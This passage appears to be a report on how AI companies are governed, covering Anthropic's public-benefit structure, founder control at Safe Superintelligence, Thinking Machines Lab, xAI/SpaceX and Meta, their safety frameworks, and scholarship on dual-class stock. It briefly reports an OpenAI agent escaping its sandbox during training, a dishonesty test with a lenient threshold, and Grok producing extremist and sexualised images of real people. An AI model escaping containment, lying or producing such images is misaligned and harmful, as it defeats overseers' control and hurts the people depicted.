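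In the prospectus, Anthropic reminds investors that its directors must balance profit against the company's public purpose. A shareholder who later loses money because Anthropic delays a model will therefore have trouble claiming they weren't warned. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compared this with Twitter's sale to Musk in 2022. He argued that Twitter's directors had to accept such a high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, and that a public benefit corporation is meant to avoid that situation.

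The same wording lets Anthropic decide how much safety is worth. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts said the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) gives investors a more specific test, which is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

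In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It was in a good position to do so when it filed. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, enough to cover more than two years of operating costs at the third quarter's rate even with no sales. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training. But it had agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a long pause could leave it paying for many chips it had no use for.

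## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab: founders with few outside checks

Unlike Anthropic, which could fund itself partly by selling its existing models during a pause in training, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has nothing to sell, by its founders' choice. Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, started SSI in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and planned to release nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, started Thinking Machines Lab and negotiated enough votes to overrule the rest of her board. Investors have given the two companies roughly $10 billion, largely because of their founders' reputations.

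### One product and a long wait

Sutskever's co-founders at Safe Superintelligence were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive who became the company's chief executive. Their public plan is a single web page, which describes the company as a laboratory with "one goal and one product", whose team, investors and business model all serve that goal. The company intends to advance AI's abilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It expects that having no product cycles or short-term commercial pressure will let it "scale in peace".

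When SSI launched, its founders didn't explain how they would pay their bills or whether they would cap investors' returns as OpenAI did, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. The company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its chief executive said then that there would probably be no product for a few years, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*. SSI raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. While that round was being arranged, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, noted that the company had no revenue. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the way to make money "will reveal itself".

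An investor who waits years for superintelligence because the eventual profit could be enormous has no obvious reason to support a further delay once the product works. Andreessen Horowitz, which joined SSI's first funding round, had opposed California's AI safety bill. Alphabet also invested, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports, although its Gemini models would compete with anything SSI released.

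### Why having no products might make a company safer

A company with customers has to weigh safety against release dates and rivals' new models. Sutskever called this the "rat race" and thought it better to stay out until SSI was ready. A pause would hurt SSI less than OpenAI, since SSI has no customers to lose to a competitor. SSI might also put less pressure on the rest of the industry, because a company that releases nothing can't prompt rivals to speed up, as Google did after ChatGPT came out.

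Sutskever also argued that SSI's money went further because other laboratories spend much of their computing power on serving customers and some of their researchers' time on product features. Patel answered with public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised in total by then. Sutskever replied that OpenAI spread this over many projects, while SSI needed only enough to prove that its own approach worked. His argument is plausible for testing an idea, but much less so for using that idea to build the best system in the world.

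The main objection is that engineers learn about failures when people use a technology. Patel pointed out that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. A laboratory that tests only in private will mainly find the problems its staff thought to look for. The public also gets no chance to prepare for a technology it has never seen.

Sutskever conceded much of this. Asked whether he still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He said he might change course because the work could take longer than expected and because people can't understand powerful AI until they see it. He now put more weight on AI being "deployed incrementally and in advance", which he said could affect SSI's plans. He added that even under the original plan, he would release the finished system gradually.

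Within 17 months of founding the company, Sutskever doubted the feature that most distinguished it from its competitors. His doubts broke no enforceable promise, because SSI had only described an intention, with no conditions attached, and he was free to revise it in an interview.

### Meta's offer and Nvidia's money

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, but Sutskever refused. In a July message published in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), he told staff and investors that the company was flattered by such interest but wanted to see its work through. His refusal is the best evidence for his plan. DeepMind's founders sold to Google while the company still had some cash, whereas Sutskever, who had raised far more, turned down what would presumably have been a very large sum.

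Sutskever's co-founder Gross left SSI on 29 June and joined Meta, so Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta, gaining "a lot of near-term liquidity" (money he could use soon), and that nobody else at SSI had joined Meta. The technical team already reported to Sutskever, so losing Gross probably did little damage to the research. But even with investors willing to wait, SSI could still lose employees to competitors offering money now.

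In the same July message, Sutskever wrote, "We have the compute". A year later, on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to its new Vera Rubin computers, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement did not give the sum, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion. At the April 2025 valuation, that would have bought about a seventh of the company.

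Sutskever said that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with what he had told Patel, because an experiment needs less computing power than a finished system. It also means that SSI could avoid commercial pressure most easily while it was small. To grow, it took money from Nvidia, which makes the chips it needs, and agreed to help Nvidia develop future hardware. Globes thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia may therefore care less than other investors about when SSI releases a product, but it still profits when SSI trains larger models.

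### The August launch that didn't happen

Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that summer that the company would launch its first model in August 2026. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to a model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name it, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?") linked his hint to SSI. Globes reported the next day that the launch might be less than a week away and, without naming a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

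FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product or paper by 25 November. In August, FutureSearch had put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 38%, and it has since cut that to 3%. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing at the end of 2028.

Sutskever may have resisted his investors, which would support the argument for having no products. The model may equally have been late or disappointing, or Baker may have been wrong about the date. SSI has not given a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it held back a dangerous model or had an ordinary delay. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it announced the decision and gave a reason that Epoch AI could examine.

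### A director with more votes than the board

Murati has the more explicit form of founder control. The Information reported in 2025 that documents for potential investors gave her a vote on the board of Thinking Machines equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would have five votes to their four. She would keep her majority however many directors were added, though she would still owe the company a director's fiduciary duty.

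*The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the founding team's shares were also to carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. At that ratio, a team that owned 1% of the stock would have slightly more than half of the shareholder vote. These votes belong to several people, so Murati might need her colleagues' support to keep control of shareholder decisions. A co-founder who left could keep their votes unless the terms cancelled them.

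Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, Murati's fellow directors could not dismiss their chief executive even if they all agreed. They also could not overrule her on whether a model was too dangerous to release.

Several investors defended the arrangement to Garfinkle. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures said it solved the familiar problem of investors gaining a board seat in each funding round until they outnumber everyone else. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought backers could probably recover their money if a large company hired the whole team, and were otherwise buying a chance to own part of the next Google. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that the provision "invalidates the core function of the board" because the other directors would have no real say over matters such as a sale of the company, but neither his argument nor the others' concerned safety.

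Investors may also take back control. Garfinkle expected later funding rounds to bring more conventional terms if the company performed poorly. Murati would then lose votes when the company was short of money and she was most tempted to release something early.

Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). The reported terms for her own board had removed one of the usual checks.

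### Votes don't keep researchers

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* reported in June 2025 that Thinking Machines Lab had raised close to $2 billion. At least three of its co-founders left within about seven months. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team.

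The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". According to a memo by Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, he told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and she fired him that Wednesday. Finviz reported that Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him. Fortune (2026) got no comment on the record from Zoph or either company, and the allegation remains unproven. On either account, Murati could dismiss a co-founder but could not stop him and two colleagues from going straight to a competitor.

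Lilian Weng also left Thinking Machines Lab, returning to OpenAI in July after months of illness, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). Her departure is weaker evidence about founder control than the others.

Murati had seen the limits of formal power at OpenAI. Her extra votes would protect her from directors like those who dismissed Altman, but not from employees who threaten to leave. Departures also weaken the safety net that Butler described, because a large company that might pay Thinking Machines for the whole team, as Microsoft paid Inflection, can instead hire researchers one at a time and pay the company nothing.

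Investors still support Thinking Machines. NVIDIA, which also invested in Safe Superintelligence, has invested in the company and agreed to supply it with at least a gigawatt of new NVIDIA computers. Both founders therefore depend on NVIDIA for money and chips, regardless of how their boards vote.

### What an outsider can check

SSI has not published a safety framework. It promises on its web page that safety will stay ahead of capability, but does not define "ahead", list any tests or name anyone who could stop the work. Anthropic's framework was not binding either, but it was specific enough for critics to show in 2026 that the company had weakened it, which nobody could do with SSI's promise.

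A promise about release would cover only part of the danger. The OpenAI agent that escaped from its sandbox in September 2026 did so during training and testing, before release. SSI is trying to build a far more capable system in private, with roughly 50 employees.

SSI might also need a different safety framework from its competitors. Sutskever told Patel that the first superintelligence might resemble a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and learns each job after deployment. Tests before release would then miss what the system learned later. SSI would have to keep checking the system in use and decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system.

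SSI treats its freedom from product cycles as a safety measure, because nobody has to approve a doubtful model to meet a deadline. One can also defend its secrecy on safety grounds. If SSI has found a better way to make AI learn, publishing it would give the method to companies that may be less careful. Sutskever thought competitors would learn from even a successful product that a different approach was possible, and would then try to work out how it was done. He also declined to explain some of his ideas to Patel, citing unspecified "circumstances" that could be commercial as easily as safety-related.

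This reply justifies keeping the research secret, but not the rules for handling it. SSI could publish who decides whether to stop training, on what evidence, and whether investors have any say, without revealing how its models learn. Before investing, Nvidia obtained what it called "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". SSI could offer the same access, in confidence, to a body with no money at stake, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

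Secrecy also depends on retaining the staff who know the secrets, and SSI's employees in California are as free to join a competitor as Inflection's were. A confidentiality agreement may protect documents and specific methods, but a former employee would still know which approaches worked and which failed.

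## xAI and Meta: strong founder control with few binding commitments

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have the kind of control that Murati negotiated at Thinking Machines Lab, but at much larger companies. Musk started xAI in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. He has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta. Both companies have published safety frameworks that their managers can rewrite, and no trust or charity oversees either company.

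### Musk's case for another AI company

In 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk warned that AI could destroy civilisation and signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He founded xAI the same year to train such models. He argued that the safest AI would be one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find people interesting and so would be unlikely to wipe them out. This argument is weak because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with laboratory mice. It also assumes that developers can reliably give a model the goals they intend.

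Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to do either.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission, in an earlier case than the one he lost in 2026. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report. In May 2025 Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI in court filings as a public benefit corporation, apparently unaware of the change.

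The status would probably not have helped anyone stop a dangerous model, but a yearly outside assessment would have given the public something to check as xAI entered a difficult year.

### A safety framework with fewer numbers each time

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover the existing version of Grok, the company's chatbot. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI had missed its deadline, and TechCrunch reported this in a story quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, about three months late.

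The August version tested for misalignment with MASK, a set of questions that measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time. AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The limit was also very generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

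In the current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to develop and release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", but sets no numerical thresholds. This is an improvement in some ways, because the rule applies to development as well as release, xAI must carry out a full assessment at least once a year, and it now considers whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale. But xAI decides what is acceptable, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the rule, whereas they could at least have checked whether a model met the poor test of 2025.

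Several of the emergency measures in xAI's framework are optional. For example, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it running would make a disaster much more likely. The brief governance section mentions internal reviews but nobody who can overrule the managers. xAI takes some of its terms from a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, so European law may give it a stronger reason to follow the framework than anything in its own governance.

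### Grok's failures and xAI's repairs

Grok posts answers on X, Musk's social network, so many of its failures are public. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. In July Grok praised Hitler after an update. xAI removed the posts, withdrew the faulty code and apologised within days.

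xAI was slower to deal with sexual images. In May 2025, the TechCrunch story quoted by 512 Pixels mentioned a report that Grok would undress photos of women on request. In January 2026 there was an international outcry after users made large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, with Grok. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

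SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad into claims that people had used its AI to create such images. The company also faced lawsuits that might become class actions and an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data. It had already temporarily lost access to some markets.

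SpaceX still offered a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. It told investors that such modes carried a heightened risk of explicit content and of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". The warning shows that managers knew about the risk and chose to keep the modes. It doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

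Meanwhile, Musk's co-founders at xAI were leaving. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and by February 2026 half of the 12 founders had gone. Their reasons varied, and few publicly complained about safety. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, who threatened to leave together, xAI's founders left one or two at a time, which gave Musk time to replace them.

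### A chief executive whom only Musk can dismiss

xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI less than a year later. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. He had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it listed its shares in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The sale reduced this to about 82.3%, the figure SpaceX gave for an offering in which the banks took up all their extra shares, as they did. He owns roughly 46% of the company, counting 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he meets certain conditions.

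SpaceX's Class B shares have ten votes each, and Musk owns 91.6% of them. Class B holders alone elect just over half of the board, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Before the listing, a group of fund overseers objected to this in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself.

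He could sell nine-tenths of his Class B shares and still choose most of the directors. The shares would generally lose their extra votes when he sold them, but he has 5.2 billion and the other holders have only about 479 million between them. If he also sold all his ordinary shares, he would still have that power while owning less than 4% of the company. The Class B holders keep the right to choose those directors as long as a single Class B share exists.

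Other shareholders would have great difficulty even raising a complaint. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and it adopted strict limits that Texas law has allowed since 2025:

- To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. For a mission lawsuit at a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million is enough.
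- To put most proposals to a vote, they must own 3% for at least six months and canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk has less than 18% in total, so nobody can meet this condition without canvassing Musk.
- To win a case against a director, they must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Carelessness about a dangerous model would not be enough.

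SpaceX thinks courts will eventually have to decide whether the rule on proposals is enforceable. A federal court has upheld a similar limit on lawsuits at another Texas company. Musk may also own businesses that compete with SpaceX, so even a strong safety rule at SpaceX would not necessarily apply to all his work on AI.

### How Zuckerberg outvotes Meta's other owners

Meta's Class B shares also have ten votes each, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 342 million Class B shares and 2,196 million ordinary shares as of April 2026. Zuckerberg therefore has about 61% of the votes with 13.5% of the stock. He could sell nearly a third of his holding and keep his majority if the shares he sold lost their extra votes, as they usually do.

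Meta's shareholders can at least get proposals onto the ballot. On 27 May 2026 they rejected all ten, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The blog post *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the results without Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes, assuming he voted against every proposal, as the board advised.

| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executives' pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
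| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess how AI chatbots affect data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate online | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Link executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The last column is an estimate because Meta doesn't publish results by class of share. One of the defeated proposals asked it to do so. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, supported that proposal by quoting Meta's warning that its founder's majority limits other shareholders' influence.

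Zuckerberg's votes decided the proposals about Meta's governance, but not the two about AI, which most other shareholders also opposed even though they asked only for reports. Equal voting rights would therefore not have made Meta more cautious about AI that day. But shareholder opinion can change quickly. A proposal about hate and antisemitism won more than 46% of independent votes in 2025, according to a calculation in another ICCR document (2026), but only about 21% a year later.

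The proposal asked the board to plan a move to equal votes over about seven years. Its sponsor, a pension fund, argued in Meta's proxy statement (2026) that Zuckerberg's control had led to repeated failures of oversight. The directors replied that the present structure lets them focus on the long term and that they supervise management independently. One of them, John Elkann, got only 44.6% of the votes in the recalculation without Zuckerberg's shares.

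### Superintelligence, and doubts about giving it away

Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and set up its superintelligence laboratory. A few months later, in October 2025, Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value in a sell-off that the pension fund attributed to alarm over AI spending. Zuckerberg continued anyway, and by April 2026 the laboratory had released its first model. He said the company was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026).

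Zuckerberg also changed his position on open release, which means publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can download and run it. In 2024 he argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Safety is a good reason for the change, since a company can't recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards. But Meta was also spending far more on its models, so it had a commercial reason to stop giving them to competitors. Zuckerberg didn't need anyone else's consent for either policy.

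Meta's Frontier AI Framework is one of 12 safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As first published in February 2025, it covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the danger that people might lose control of an AI system. It sorted models into three levels:

- **Moderate:** the model would not help significantly with a catastrophic attack, so Meta could release it.
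- **High:** the model would help significantly but not make the attack possible. Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" the attack, and Meta could not prevent this with safeguards. It would stop development.

The promise to stop development was stronger than a promise to delay a launch. But the word "uniquely" made the critical level hard to reach, because a model might not count if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Meta's own managers would also decide which level applied, under a chief executive who had just made superintelligence the company's main ambition.

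### What a free hand has achieved

The best evidence that founder control permits long-term investments comes from rockets and satellites. SpaceX started deploying its Starlink internet satellites in 2019, and Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX is now making a similar investment in AI. Its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX spent another $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment for it. Directors who feared losing their seats might have cut that budget. Zuckerberg's refusal to retreat after the October sell-off is comparable, although its results are less clear. An investment of $100 in Meta at the end of 2020 had grown to $243 five years later, compared with $445 for the group of companies Meta uses as a benchmark.

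None of this shows that the money improved safety. A founder who can ignore investors could also sustain a long pause, which would be the most valuable use of such control. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg is publicly known to have held back a frontier model for long on safety grounds.

There is also some evidence of quick correction. xAI fixed Grok within days in July 2025, and Meta reorganised its AI research within months of a poor model. But xAI was repairing its own mistake, and Meta was trying to catch up with competitors. Quick decisions can also remove safeguards, as when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its content rules in January 2025. Its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's content decisions, complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it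 can only make recommendations on policy.

### Who could have made them stop

Nobody inside either company could have stopped its founder for long. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them, while SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk. Yann LeCun objected to Meta's research plans and eventually left the company. The fund overseers' letter did not change SpaceX's voting rules.

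People outside the companies had more success. Shareholders who sued in Delaware got Zuckerberg to drop a plan for nonvoting shares in 2017. In November 2025, he and other Meta directors agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over privacy for $190 million. SpaceX's investors would need a $53 billion stake to bring that kind of case. Some governments temporarily blocked Grok, which helped push xAI to restrict its image tools. Apple and Google could also restrict access by removing an app from their stores if it breaks their rules.

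These outsiders mostly act after people have been harmed, and they act on images, privacy and share rights. None of them routinely decides whether a new model is safe enough to train or release.

A large customer could also put pressure on Musk. His largest in AI is Anthropic, a competitor, which has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. A year of those payments is more than four times the AI business's 2025 revenue. Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could threaten to leave over a safety dispute. But it would then have to replace about 325,000 chips, and Musk could equally threaten to end the arrangement himself.

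## The general case for and against founder control

Musk and Zuckerberg are extreme cases of an arrangement that legal scholars have long argued about. Most of the argument is about whether investors do better or worse financially when they can't remove a founder. Some of it also applies to safety, but an important part does not, because most of the people an unsafe model might hurt are not investors.

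### Investors who can't see what the founder sees

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, illustrate the case for control with Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company. They wanted to sell cars at once, he wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the company down. At his second company, investors replaced him. He insisted on controlling the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it made him famous. The argument has six steps:

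1. A founder has a plan and sincerely believes it will earn more than the market return.
2. Investors can't fully check the plan. Explaining it might give it away to competitors, or it may depend on the founder's own judgement.
3. Plans take years, and most suffer setbacks. After one, investors can't easily tell whether the founder is incompetent or unlucky.
4. No contract can settle in advance what to do in every such case, so whoever has control decides.
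5. Investors with control may therefore stop a plan that would have worked.
6. If the plan does work, everyone gains in proportion to their shares, so investors can benefit from having given up control.

Goshen and Hamdani's argument is modest. They point out that the company that replaced Henry Ford became Cadillac and also did well, so the story doesn't show that founders are always right. They also consider dual-class stock the riskiest arrangement for investors. They prefer founders to keep control by owning a large part of the company, which gives them the same freedom but more to lose. Musk, who owns about 46% of SpaceX, is closer to this than Zuckerberg, who owns 13.5% of Meta.

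### When the founder wants to be careful

Ford quarreled with his investors over delaying a product until it was ready, and a founder worried about safety might want the same kind of delay. Investors would find it hard to judge, because the test results may be ambiguous or secret and a delay for safety looks much like one caused by bad engineering. When Safe Superintelligence released nothing in August 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or bad engineering. So the claim that investors can't verify what a founder knows applies at least as strongly to safety as to profit.

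However, the last step of the argument fails. Ford's shareholders shared the profits of his stubbornness, but if a founder holds back a dangerous model, the public gets most of the benefit while shareholders bear most of the cost. Goshen and Hamdani assume in a footnote that founders and investors value control only for its effect on their returns, so their theory doesn't cover a founder who would give up returns for safety. A public benefit corporation partly solves this problem, because its investors know when they buy that the directors may sacrifice some profit.

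Founders also get worse feedback about safety than about profit. A carmaker eventually finds out whether people want its cars. If an AI company shelves a model and no disaster follows, nobody knows whether the founder prevented one or delayed a safe model. A founder could be too cautious or too reckless for years without finding out.

Founder control protects reckless founders as much as cautious ones. If Ford had been wrong, his investors would have lost money they had chosen to risk, and they could have paid less for their shares to allow for that, but the victims of an unsafe AI model would not have agreed to the risk. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, therefore considers the effects on society as well as on investors. Founder control helps safety only if the founder is more cautious than whoever would otherwise decide. Meta's other shareholders mostly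 opposed the AI proposals too.

### A founder with 2% of the company

The best-known argument against permanent control is that a controller's abilities can decline over time. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) are sceptical of dual-class listings, but argue that even supporters should want them to have an end date. Sumner Redstone was one of Hollywood's most successful figures when his media company, Viacom, adopted shares with unequal votes in 1990. In 2016, when he was 93, a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer read, write or speak coherently. The public owned about 90% of Viacom but could do nothing about it. Snap's founders were 26 and 28 around the time it listed, so their control could last for fifty years.

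Founders also tend to sell shares as they get older, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a company worth $500 billion and controls the vote. An acquisition that destroys $5 billion of value costs the founder $100 million and the other shareholders $4.9 billion. If the founder would pay more than $100 million for the prestige of the deal, going ahead is rational for the founder.

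The same arithmetic explains why founders keep control after it stops being useful. Let *f* be the fraction the founder owns, *G* the amount by which the company's value would rise if every share had one vote, and *B* what control is worth to the founder personally. A founder who gives up control gains *fG* and loses *B*, so they will agree only if *G* is greater than *B*/*f*. The table assumes *B* is $1 billion.

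| Founder's ownership | Rise in value needed before the founder gives up control |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 20% | $5 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion |

Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that nobody should rely on founders to end these arrangements voluntarily. They propose a sunset clause of ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unconnected with the founder could vote to extend.

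Although only 2%, the founder's stake is worth $10 billion and may be most of what he or she owns. The founder therefore still has a strong incentive not to ruin the company, but a much weaker one to avoid waste that wouldn't threaten its survival.

A founder with a small stake also loses less money by being cautious. If a pause costs the company $20 billion, a founder who owns 2% loses $400 million, while one who owns half loses $10 billion. Money therefore has less influence on the decision of a founder with a small stake, and beliefs, conscience and ambition have more. Anthropic's seven founders would together own about 2% after the gifts they have pledged, so outsiders have some reason for both comfort and worry.

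A larger stake would not fully solve the problem, because companies rarely pay for all the harm they do. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage and the company had to pay $10 billion of it, the founder with 2% would lose $200 million and the founder with half would lose $5 billion. Neither would bear any of the other $90 billion.

A sunset clause might also come too late for AI. It works well against a founder who slowly loses touch, but a ten-year clause adopted in 2026 would leave the founder in charge until 2036. OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

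### What share returns can and can't measure

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that the proportion of newly listed American companies whose shares carry unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. The increase was concentrated among venture-backed technology companies still run by their founders. Adams and Ferreira argue that this challenges the view that shares with extra votes mainly entrench founders, and suggest that investors may value preserving a founder's vision. The increase may equally show that founders had more bargaining power. Goshen and Hamdani noted that founders get better terms when investors compete to fund them.

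Ritter, using a different sample, counted 37 dual-class companies among 90 listings in 2025, or 41%, compared with one of 71 in 1980. He also calculated investors' returns in the three years after each listing from 1980 to 2024.

| Average three-year return | Dual-class | One class of share |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| All companies, relative to the market | −6.7% | −22.0% |
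| Technology companies | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| Technology companies, relative to the market | +13.8% | −15.4% |
| Technology companies, relative to firms of similar size and valuation | +18.6% | −2.4% |

These figures make it hard to argue that dual-class stock has been a disaster for people who bought it, especially in technology. But they don't show that the extra votes caused the better returns. Founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes. The two groups also come largely from different periods. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class technology listings took place after 2014, compared with 7% of the others. Comparing each company with the market corrects for only part of this difference. Three years is also too short to test an argument about founders who stay for decades.

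Share returns don't measure safety. Investors mark down a share for harm to outsiders only if they expect the company to pay for it. A company that skips its safety tests and avoids an accident will usually earn more than one that tests properly. Most of Ritter's 9,253 companies could not have caused a catastrophe, and 45 years of returns can't reflect a kind of accident that has never happened.

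### Changing the terms after investors have paid

Goshen and Hamdani are sympathetic to founders, but they think courts should protect investors when a founder changes the terms after they have invested. In their example, investors accept a founder's control because it depends on holding a large stake, and the founder then finds a way to keep control without the stake. They complained that Delaware's courts were too willing to allow this.

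In October 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery blocked such a change at Cloudflare, an internet security company. The plan would have let the company's co-founders sell billions of dollars in stock and still control the vote, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*. Cloudflare called it a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged. A special committee of directors had considered the plan for the company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court found shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving the committee had acted to appease the founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn.

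The ruling stops the plan for now but doesn't decide whether the committee behaved that way. It also doesn't forbid founder control. A committee that had bargained hard and got something valuable in return might have satisfied the court. The judge, Travis Laster, sent his own ruling to the Delaware Supreme Court for review. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argued in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* that boards should not find this reassuring. The appeal is pending, and Cloudflare has asked for a fast decision, according to *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (Cedar News, 2026).

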